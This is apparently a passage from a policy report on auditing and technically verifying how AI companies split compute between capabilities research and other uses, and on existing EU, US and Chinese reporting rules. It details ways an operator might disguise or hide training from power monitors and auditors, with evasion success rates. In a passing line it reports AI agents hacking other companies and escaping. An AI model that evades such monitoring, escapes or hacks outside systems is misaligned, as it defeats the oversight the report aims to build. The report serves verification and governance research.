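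Financial auditing methods work well for compute records. Financial auditors often sample accounts by picking individual dollars at random, much like the sampling of chip-hours in the example. They also confirm balances with outsiders. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in banks turned out not to exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking a key bank directly. A compute auditor should likewise get rental records from the cloud provider, not from the company that rented the chips.

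Compute auditors lack an agreed rulebook. Nobody has yet written standards for when an experiment counts as capabilities research that are as detailed as the accounting standards for when a sale counts as revenue. Accountants also have decades of cases to consult.

### How much other schemes depend on it

Lifland thinks nearly all pacing schemes short of switching off the chips require verifying how compute is allocated. An auditor would have to confirm that the visible chips did what the company reported and that no others were in use.

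One example of Lifland's point is a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model in its own research. The rule does not mention compute, but an auditor would need a complete log to check which model every internal job ran and to separate internal jobs from customers' jobs. The auditor would also need the log to make sure that no outside firm was using the new model for research that then came back to the company.

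Lifland concedes that a simple delay to training runs might not need the full system, but he warns that China could steal the better methods that accumulate during the delay. To slow the search for methods as well, a regulator would have to know how much compute goes into it.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. In their reply, Lifland and romeo consider compute caps about equally good or slightly better, and would support whichever policy was much more feasible politically. If Lifland is right, both policies need the same log. But dividing research into safety and capabilities matters less under a waiting period without exemptions, because the auditor must recognise AI research but need not decide what kind it is. Lifland's argument therefore supports the log and the inventory more strongly than the published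 percentages.

### Cost, speed and disputed categories

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". Limits on chip-hours are easy to measure and agree to, but this is much less true of the categories of compute use, on which any percentage cap depends.

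Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, even when a company redescribes its work to avoid falling under it. An audit could test this by having two people classify the same sample separately. In the worked example, if they disagreed about 5% of the other work, the doubtful jobs would amount to 3.7% of the company's compute, three times the sampling margin. As a fallback in such cases, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development. This would make the categories clearer, but useful safety research would have to compete for capped compute.

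The auditors' wages would be a minor expense. At four hours a job, auditing 400 jobs every two weeks would take 20 full-time auditors. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $10 million, or about 0.03% of Anthropic's compute bill at its recent annual rate. The time researchers spent documenting jobs and answering questions about them could cost more. A company might also delay urgent experiments while it decided how to classify them.

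Audits also have to keep pace with AI development. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) warns in its standfirst that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Classifying jobs may become harder as models improve, especially if AI agents design most of the jobs, but counting chip-hours does not. Leicht doubts that quarterly reports would be frequent enough in 2027. Reports every two weeks would shorten the delay but leave auditors only two weeks to finish each sample.

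## Testing independently whether declared workloads are what they claim to be

An auditor who samples a company's log depends on the company to have kept it honestly. To avoid relying on the company's records, a verifier can test the declared work itself by repeating some of it, measuring the chips from outside, or recording what enters and leaves the building. Researchers have designed most of these tests for a state checking a rival, which is the hardest case, but many would also work on a domestic company.

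### Compute accounting

Compute accounting extends the comparison of recorded and available chip-hours in the worked audit. The verifier subtracts only the chip-hours of jobs it has confirmed from the total available, and the operator passes if the remainder is too small for a violation.

Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s declares its work for 30 days.

- The chips had 72 million chip-hours available.
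- The verifier confirms declared jobs that took 64 million.
- It also confirms that chips were switched off for 4 million.
- That leaves 4 million chip-hours, or 5.6%, unexplained.

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours are enough for 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator has therefore ruled out a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP that month, but not one of 10^24 FLOP.

The difficult part is knowing how many chip-hours a declared job needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator may still be honest, because training programs often repeat calculations that the usual formula for training compute counts only once. To correct a model's errors, the program needs intermediate results from when the model made its prediction. Storing them all takes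 a lot of memory, so programs often discard some and calculate them again. Repeating the whole prediction stage would add only about a third, however, so an excess of 50% is on the high side.

A verifier who sees 1.5 × 10^25 operations has to decide whether the extra 5 × 10^24 were repeats or a second job. If the verifier allows every job 50% extra, an operator whose program repeats nothing can use the whole allowance for undeclared work.

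Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting:

- **Assume that declared jobs ran efficiently.** The verifier divides the declared operations by the chips' peak speed and the best utilisation it thinks possible, and accepts only that many chip-hours.
- **Estimate the operations from measurements such as power.** The margin is wide, as the β bound of Kimpson and colleagues showed.
- **Compare each chip's power pattern with the one its declared job should produce.** Only the chip-hours that match count as explained.

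Assuming that operators are efficient can cast suspicion on an honest one. Suppose a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, which is a utilisation of about 39%. If the verifier thinks 50% was possible, it accepts only 5.6 million chip-hours, and more than a fifth of the time is left unexplained even though the operator's declaration is true.

### Re-execution

All three methods require the verifier to confirm that declared jobs ran, and the most direct way is to run a sample of them again. For a training run, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals and keeps the code, the data and the random numbers the program used. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training between them, and compares its result with the operator's. For inference, the verifier picks random requests and runs the model on them again.

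*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into the chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Inspectors could collect the snapshots later, and the operator would have to show which training run had produced each one. Without something like this, the operator alone decides which work the verifier can re-run.

If a verifier checks k records at random and a fraction p of all the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records. In the example above, 0.1% of the available time is 72,000 chip-hours,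 enough for about 10^23 FLOP, which is a tenth of the lowest limit in the treaties proposed in 2025.

Repeating the training covered by one record can take a lot of computing, however. If the operator of a 100,000-chip run saves the model once an hour, the training between two copies takes 100,000 chip-hours. A verifier with 1,000 chips of the same type would need more than four days to repeat it. Saving copies more often reduces the computing needed for each check but takes more storage.

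A random sample also tests only the declared records. The chips may have done other work, so the verifier still has to account for the remaining hours. A match doesn't prove that the training happened as described either, because an operator might be able to construct a record that reproduces correctly without having done the work. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues list additional tests, which include requiring random starting values and a random data order, or checking each copy of the model for memorization of the data it was last trained on. Researchers have tried only some of these tests, in limited experiments. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

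Re-execution can confirm that the code and data in a company's log are the ones that ran, but not what the work was for.

Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same program often differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a solution for inference, in which the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers, so the two should choose nearly the same words. The method reliably detected models that used 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money, within 300 tokens of output. Its developers have released it for vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

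Other systems let customers check a provider's work. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider commit to a particular model in advance and then audits randomly chosen answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes recomputing selected blocks of a model's calculations in a protected part of a chip, for both fine-tuning and inference. These systems mainly guard against providers that substitute a cheaper model or make up results. In *IMMACULATE*'s analysis, a provider that only wants to cut costs does best by recording its calculations honestly. An operator hiding a training run has a different motive and may be willing to spend heavily to avoid detection.

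Someone also has to own the machines that repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures a state's AI code and model weights could be as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and run the chips, and the operator would control what leaves the building, so that only an agreed answer such as "pass" or "fail" gets out. They list building such clusters as work still to be done.

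### Why training shows up in the power supply

When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and communicating. Each chip processes its share of the data at the same time as the others, which takes a lot of power. The chips must then exchange results before any of them can start the next step, and power drops by about 30%. In a large run, this cycle takes roughly a second. Because the chips go through it together, a meter for the whole building can detect it. Inference has no shared cycle like this, because requests start and finish at different times and the work changes from one step to the next.

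A probe on a single chip can pick up another sign of training, a brief dip in power at the end of each step. The dip occurs because the chip is updating the model's parameters, which involves more reading and writing of memory than arithmetic.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings cover 17 open language models during training and inference, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

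The two researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the recordings, even though it had not been trained on that disguise. It detected only 48% to 88% for the hardest one, but adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

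A test run every five seconds would run 17,280 times a day, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 170 false alarms per chip per day. A verifier would have to combine many readings before acting on them.

### Detecting training from a building's meter

Using one meter for a whole building would take far less equipment than putting a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a site where one large job takes 90% of the computing power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half.

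The pace of a real training run drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. The three researchers therefore used a method from sonar that tracks a changing frequency. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of the training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the pace was steady but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

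The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Many utility meters report only about every 15 minutes, so the verifier would have to install its own.

Only one of eight strategies for hiding the rhythm often defeated the tracking method. In its most effective form, it hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods. When the verifier watched for a full day, it caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Nearly all of the other 13% would have escaped detection even if the verifier had watched for longer.

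However, the strategy made training much less efficient. In experiments with a small language model, its two forms needed 93% and 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. An operator who disguises a run this way therefore has to hide nearly twice as many chip-hours, or more, from compute accounting. It is unknown whether a very large model would need as much extra compute.

The detection rates also come entirely from simulated data. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the three researchers designed the inference part themselves and had no recordings from a real site to check it against. Other regular work, such as a large batch of inference with no user waiting, might set off the same alarm. The meter must also be between the chips and any equipment that evens out the site's power draw.

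This test works best at a site whose operator has declared no large training runs. A company under a cap on capabilities research may still train models, and the meter can't show which run produced a rhythm or how large that run is. It also can't distinguish answering customers from generating text for the company's own training, since both are inference.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

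Kimpson recorded the current that an H200 draws during permitted work, then used a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. The monitor didn't have to recognise training, so it needed no examples of training or of ways to disguise it.

The experiment produced 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared workloads were reading prompts, generating text and idling, all with one small model. On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. This slightly overstates its performance, because in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began.

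The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Nearly all of that time was idle and only 28 minutes were inference, so the true rate on a busy chip could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. A verifier might monitor a random sample of chips, or investigate only when many raise an alarm together, but Kimpson's experiment on one chip can't show how well either would work.

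The method depends on the reference recordings of permitted work. When these left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. The verifier would notice that failure, but might not notice a corrupted reference. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor can end up treating training as normal. It then raises no alarm on either hidden training or declared work. In some of Kimpson's tests, this happened when training made up only a few per cent of the reference.

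An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the recordings used to define normal work contained only text generation, but those used to set the alarm threshold also included idle time. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms.

Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the reference recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training workloads. The badly calibrated monitor flagged only 0.17% of such workloads, so a single test would have exposed it. A subtler corruption could still pass the test, because ordinary training is easier to recognise than well-hidden training.

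An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor also flagged undeclared non-AI programs almost always, so an inspector would have to find out what the chip had been doing. This matters little for compute accounting, because every undeclared hour belongs in the unexplained remainder whatever the chip was running.

### Six layers of verification

In 2025 Baker and colleagues sorted the possible checks into six largely independent layers. Each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so using several would protect against a weakness in any one of them. The table below also includes cryptographic proofs, which are not one of the six.

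| Check | What the operator has to expose | What the verifier has to trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale in basic form, but probably not secure against a state |
| 2. Network taps | Fingerprints of traffic, and samples of the data for guarded analysis | The taps and the guards at the site | Designs only |
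| 3. Outside sensors with re-execution | Power readings, and samples of code, data and models for guarded analysis | The sensors, the reference recordings and the guarded cluster | Tests on single chips and simulated sites |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Some of the company's claims, shown to its staff | The willingness of staff to report | Could start soon |
| 5. Interviews | Access to staff, within an agreed scope | Its own ability to notice lies | Could start soon |
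| 6. National intelligence | Nothing voluntarily | Its own agencies | In use, with unclear effectiveness |
| Cryptographic proofs | A mathematical commitment to the model | The proof method and its software | Practical for some claims about finished models, too expensive for whole training runs |

**On-chip reporting** gives the most detailed view of what a chip does. Some AI chips can already run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, which lets two parties test a model without revealing their secrets to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this feature, called Confidential Computing, in a pilot with Anthropic. Chips could in principle sign a record of every job in the same way. But according to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware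 flaws in chips they have already sold.

A simpler kind of on-chip reporting uses the power, temperature and memory-use readings that Nvidia chips already provide. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads.

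These results are reliable only if the operator can't alter the readings. In Rahman and Tajdari's model of a cloud service, customers don't control the software that collects the readings, so a provider could use this method on companies that rent its chips. A company that runs its own machines could forge the readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore recommend a probe that belongs to the verifier, although installing one requires access to the building and probably a continuous presence there.

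**Network monitoring** is hardest between individual chips, where a tap would have to handle about a terabyte of data per second and manufacturers would have to redesign the connections. Cankaya and colleagues instead propose a device at the data centre's boundary. For all data entering or leaving, it would calculate hashes, which are short fingerprints that don't reveal the data. The verifier would keep the hashes and could later demand the original data behind a random sample, so that the computations could be re-run in a guarded facility.

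The design uses optical splitters to let both sides watch the same signal, so they don't need a processor that both trust. It would not stop undeclared work inside the building, but the operator could not bring out the results without creating traffic that it would have to explain. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, and estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version.

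Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting network connections as well as monitoring them. Inspectors would divide a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. In each training step for a model with 70 billion parameters, the groups would have to exchange about 140 gigabytes of corrections to the model, while sending a long written answer takes only a few kilobytes. The chips could therefore serve customers but not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart rate this highly feasible within a year, without any access to code. It could become less effective as researchers find ways to train over slow connections, and it might block permitted work with images or video.

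**Cryptographic proofs** let an operator prove a statement about a model without showing the model to anyone. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving a whole training run of a large language model prohibitively demanding in computation. Their method proves only how well the finished model does on text an auditor chose. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. These times don't depend on how long the training lasted, which makes the method practical. But for the same reason, the proof doesn't show how much compute the training used, so it can't verify a compute ceiling.

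*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies proofs to random parts of the inference calculations of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its method can confirm that an answer came from a particular set of weights, but an outside check has to establish that these weights belong to the model the company named. Like re-execution, such a proof covers only work the operator has declared.

Giving inspectors more access can replace much of this technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors allowed to read the code running on the chips can tell permitted work from forbidden work without any new device, although they need some assurance that they are seeing the real code. A domestic regulator could demand such access by law and use re-execution to confirm what the inspectors saw. Rival states are unlikely to grant that access, and the monitoring devices are not yet secure enough to replace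 it. Baker and colleagues judge that an agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

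## What regulators can already demand to see

A domestic regulator can demand logs, code or chip counts only if a law gives it the right to. As of December 2026, the EU and California require AI developers to document or publish some facts about their largest models, and the EU and China collect data on data centres' electricity use. None of these rules requires companies to report how they split their compute between research and customers, and most proposed ceilings would limit that split.

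### Training compute in the European Union

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses that threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. In an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, the legislators reason that developers can give notice before a large run ends because they allocate compute to it in advance. The notice may still arrive after the run ends, since 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in three days.

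The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A low threshold helps anyone checking compliance with a ceiling, because it brings more training runs to the Commission's attention, but it also requires developers of less capable models to do the same paperwork.

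Developers must also keep technical documentation on each model, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI* lists compute, training time and energy consumption among its contents. Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which turns this list into specific figures. IBF Solutions' copy of the *Model Documentation Form* asks for:

- the compute used for training, in FLOP, to at least two significant figures
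- the training time in calendar days and in hardware days, such as H100-days, to at least one significant figure
- the energy used for training, in MWh, or "N/A" if the developer cannot estimate it because a cloud or hardware provider has not supplied the necessary information
- the compute needed for a sample inference task, such as generating 100,000 tokens

The last item shows how much work one task takes, but not how much compute the company uses to serve customers. Rounding can also reduce a run of 1.49 million H100-days to 1 million on the form, which leaves out a third of the chip time.

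Signatories complete the documentation when they put a model on the market and keep old versions of it for ten years. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these developers, sees it only on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*. Signatories therefore don't have to report regularly, and they don't need to complete the form for a model they never release. Even when the AI Office has the figures, checking them is difficult. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the challenges of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

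### What the Commission may inspect

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer complies with the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

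Access under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) may include a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission may also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

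However, these powers exist to enforce the Act, which sets no limit on research compute, so the Commission probably could not demand a company's job log just to check a voluntary promise. It would have a better case if the company had listed the promise among its measures against systemic risk, which the Act requires the company to reduce, but nobody has tested this reading.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Much capabilities research involves such models. The duty to give notice before training ends shows that the Act covers some unreleased models, but which ones is in dispute.

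The first dispute of this kind is already under way, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies. Euronews covered it in mid-October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

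Under *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's reported revenue for 2025 was $4.5 billion, so its maximum fine in 2026 is about $135 million. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, the company spends that much on compute every 30 hours. The maximum will rise steeply in 2027 because Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast.

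The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which would probably worry a developer more than the fine. But the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as its first choice and the formal powers as a fallback. Businesses that build products on a model can report breaches through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), though they would rarely know what happens on a developer's research cluster.

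### Europe's data-centre reports

A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, covers data centres rather than models. Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report each site's power capacity, total energy use, the share that goes to computing equipment, water use and waste heat every year. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

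The 500 kW reporting threshold is low enough to be useful. At 1,275 watts per chip, 500 kW powers about 390 H100s, and satellites can reliably identify only sites at least 20 times that size. But in the first round of reporting, in 2024, only about a third of the eligible data centres submitted data. Each member state sets its own penalties. The Commission keeps figures for individual sites confidential and publishes only combined ones. The reports also don't show which AI company rents the chips or what it uses them for.

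### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement that came closer to a register of chips. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes as the first real-world example of a compute threshold. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, as well as the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The site with 100,000 H100s in the first worked example is almost exactly at the cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and at twice the threshold in 8-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

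California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law requires no outside audit.

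SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on compute in 13 minutes. The ban could still give a voluntary limit on compute use some legal force. If a company wrote into its framework that capabilities research would stay below 20% of its compute, falsely claiming to have stayed below that limit might break the law. But the company could change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

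SB 53's threshold already looks high. If McCandlish's remark about Anthropic's training runs includes fine-tuning, most of the models the company released in 2026 fell below the threshold, so the law's rules on individual models didn't apply to them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its compute threshold is the same, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise the companies. IFP points out that neither state's law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and that neither would have made OpenAI disclose that its models had escaped and hacked other companies.

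Securities law has harsher penalties, including up to five years in prison for wilfully lying in a share-offering document. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not the chip-hours behind it or the split between capabilities and safety research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments made with President Trump. In early December the White House added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what standards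 the auditors will apply.

Breaking a voluntary commitment is not automatically illegal, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its commitment. Auditors who already have access to a company's systems could add a compute report fairly cheaply, but they will have little reason to unless the January standards require one.

### American electricity data

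Utilities know how much electricity a data centre takes from the grid because they bill for it, but regulators often know less. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation at the time of a White House pledge on electricity prices, noted that there was no standard federal or state reporting. It gave the example of xAI's site in Memphis, where flights commissioned by civil society groups revealed the company's use of unpermitted gas turbines.

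The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) can make companies answer surveys. In early 2024 it used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the EIA agreed to drop the survey and destroy the answers it had received.

A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that draw 75 MW or more to be able to cut their power use when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. Officials can therefore switch off a data centre in a power shortage, but they still have no right to know what its chips were doing.

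### China's energy reviews

In China, any project, including a data centre, that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year (an average of about 0.6 MW) needs planning officials to review and approve its energy use before construction can start. Under rules from 2023, the operator must apply again if actual consumption exceeds the approved amount by 10% or more. The approved amount works much like an energy ceiling for a single site, except that the operator can ask officials to raise it. Officials can withdraw an approval that the operator obtained with false documents.

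The government also limits energy overhead. A 2024 action plan set a maximum power usage effectiveness of 1.25 for new large data centres, and 1.2 in the country's designated computing hubs. Officials enforce such limits through inspections and electricity prices. For example, Beijing's rules add 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour for data centres with a ratio above 1.4, and 0.5 yuan above 1.8. At the lower rate, a site that draws 100 MW all year pays an extra 175 million yuan. But a limit on this ratio restricts only cooling and power losses, so an operator could double the number of chips in an efficient building and still comply.

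Provincial and city officials do much of the checking, and they also compete with one another for data centre investment. A foreign government relying on these reviews would have to trust those officials.

### A promise to stay below 20%

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What the company reports | To whom and how often | Who checks | Cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute, time and energy for training released models | AI Office, on request, plus a notice within two weeks above 10^25 FLOP | AI Office or its experts, when they choose to | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
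| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Each site's power capacity and energy use | National or EU database, every year | National authorities | Varies by country |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries and incidents | The public and a state office, about every three months for risk summaries | No outside auditor, but the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and a state office, within 72 hours for incidents | State office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
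| White House accord | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Not yet clear | Auditors the company hires | No fixed penalty |
| China's energy reviews | Planned energy use, and large increases over it | Planning officials, before construction and after a large increase | Mostly local officials | Loss of approval |

Suppose a company has promised to use less than 20% of its compute for capabilities research, and one regulator has every report in the table. To make the regulator's work easier, suppose also that the company owns all its data centres, that they are all in the EU and contain only H100s, and that the company released one large model during the year.

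- The energy reports show that the computing equipment used 1.1 million MWh. At 1,275 watts per chip, that is about 100,000 H100s running all year, or 876 million chip-hours.
- The model's documentation gives its training time as 1 million H100-days, or 24 million chip-hours. That is 2.7% of the total.
- Because the form allows rounding to one significant figure, the true share could be anywhere from 2.6% to 4.1%.
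- The Californian documents describe risks and safeguards and contain no compute figures.

The regulator can therefore say that training this model used about 3% of the company's compute. The other 97% might have been used to serve customers or run experiments.

The regulator could try to estimate the rest of the company's research and training compute from other companies' figures. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of what a developer spends on research and training compute. If the same range held for this company's chip-hours, research and training would have taken between 12% and 43% of its compute. The company may therefore have stayed well within its promised limit or used twice what it promised. The estimate also doesn't separate capabilities research from safety research.

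A real regulator would know even less. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and many of the data centres that American developers use are in the United States, where the EU's energy reporting rules don't apply. No single authority receives all these reports. To judge the promise, the regulator would need to know the total chip-hours available and how many went to capabilities research, and it would need the right to check both figures against the company's records.

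### Proposals for new reports

A legislature could create that reporting duty without any new technology. California's SB 27 would do so by requiring a monthly report. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would, according to IFP, require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those duties would give officials a better view inside the companies, but they don't include reporting how a company allocates its compute.

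IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers, arguing that the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy. But it recommends keeping this disclosure voluntary and limiting legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave. That would spare companies a new burden, but the company with the most to hide could decline to publish.

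Proposals for energy reporting differ in how useful they would be for checking a ceiling. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to have the EIA collect each data centre's use of electricity for computing, cooling and other purposes, then publish anonymised statistics. Grid planners could use these statistics, but outsiders could not use them to check a particular company. The AI Now Institute's *Oversight* proposes making monthly public figures for each site a condition of its permit, to show whether the site had exceeded the capacity in its "will serve" letter, the utility's agreement to supply it. The institute, which is critical of the data-centre boom, also wants real penalties. It cites Phoenix, which requires these letters but has no way to make sure data centres keep to them.

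### Building the state's ability to verify

IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce a domestic limit today. Its larger proposals are mainly for international agreements, which would otherwise require giving inspectors intrusive access or shutting data centres down. It says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even by optimistic measures.

The main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would lead it with the industry. The consortium would decide which claims about computing most need verifying, fund prototypes and lend researchers the hardware to test them on.

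It would also run a cheating contest. Each team would get a small cluster, perhaps under 1 MW, and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The field needs this evidence because researchers have mostly tested their methods against disguises they designed themselves.

The consortium would then coordinate work on a fully verifiable data centre. Meters, secure chips and spot checks may each work in a laboratory but fail or cost too much when engineers combine them in a working data centre. IFP expects this to take several pilot projects and wants intelligence agencies to try to defeat the checks.

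The early stages would be cheap by the industry's standards. One rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million, and IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for prototypes would cost perhaps tens of millions. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day. The expensive part may come later, when operators have to install and maintain the devices in data centres they have already built. If no government ever agreed to a limit, much of that money would be wasted, although IFP thinks companies could use the same technology to prove other things, such as that they had not trained on dangerous virology data.

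The risk of misuse is harder to estimate. IFP's own criteria rule out a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. A consortium led partly by the industry carries some of that risk, because the largest developers could favour checks that smaller rivals cannot afford. IFP also wants CAISI to sign research contracts with the companies and place staff inside them. Officials would learn a great deal from this, but they might become reluctant to accuse their partners of cheating.

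Officials could misuse the access too, by investigating only companies they disliked or passing one company's secrets to another. IFP favours devices that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a company has kept an agreement. These would protect trade secrets better than having inspectors read code, but they would not stop a government from choosing its targets unfairly.

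## Judging whether a ceiling will hold as a commitment

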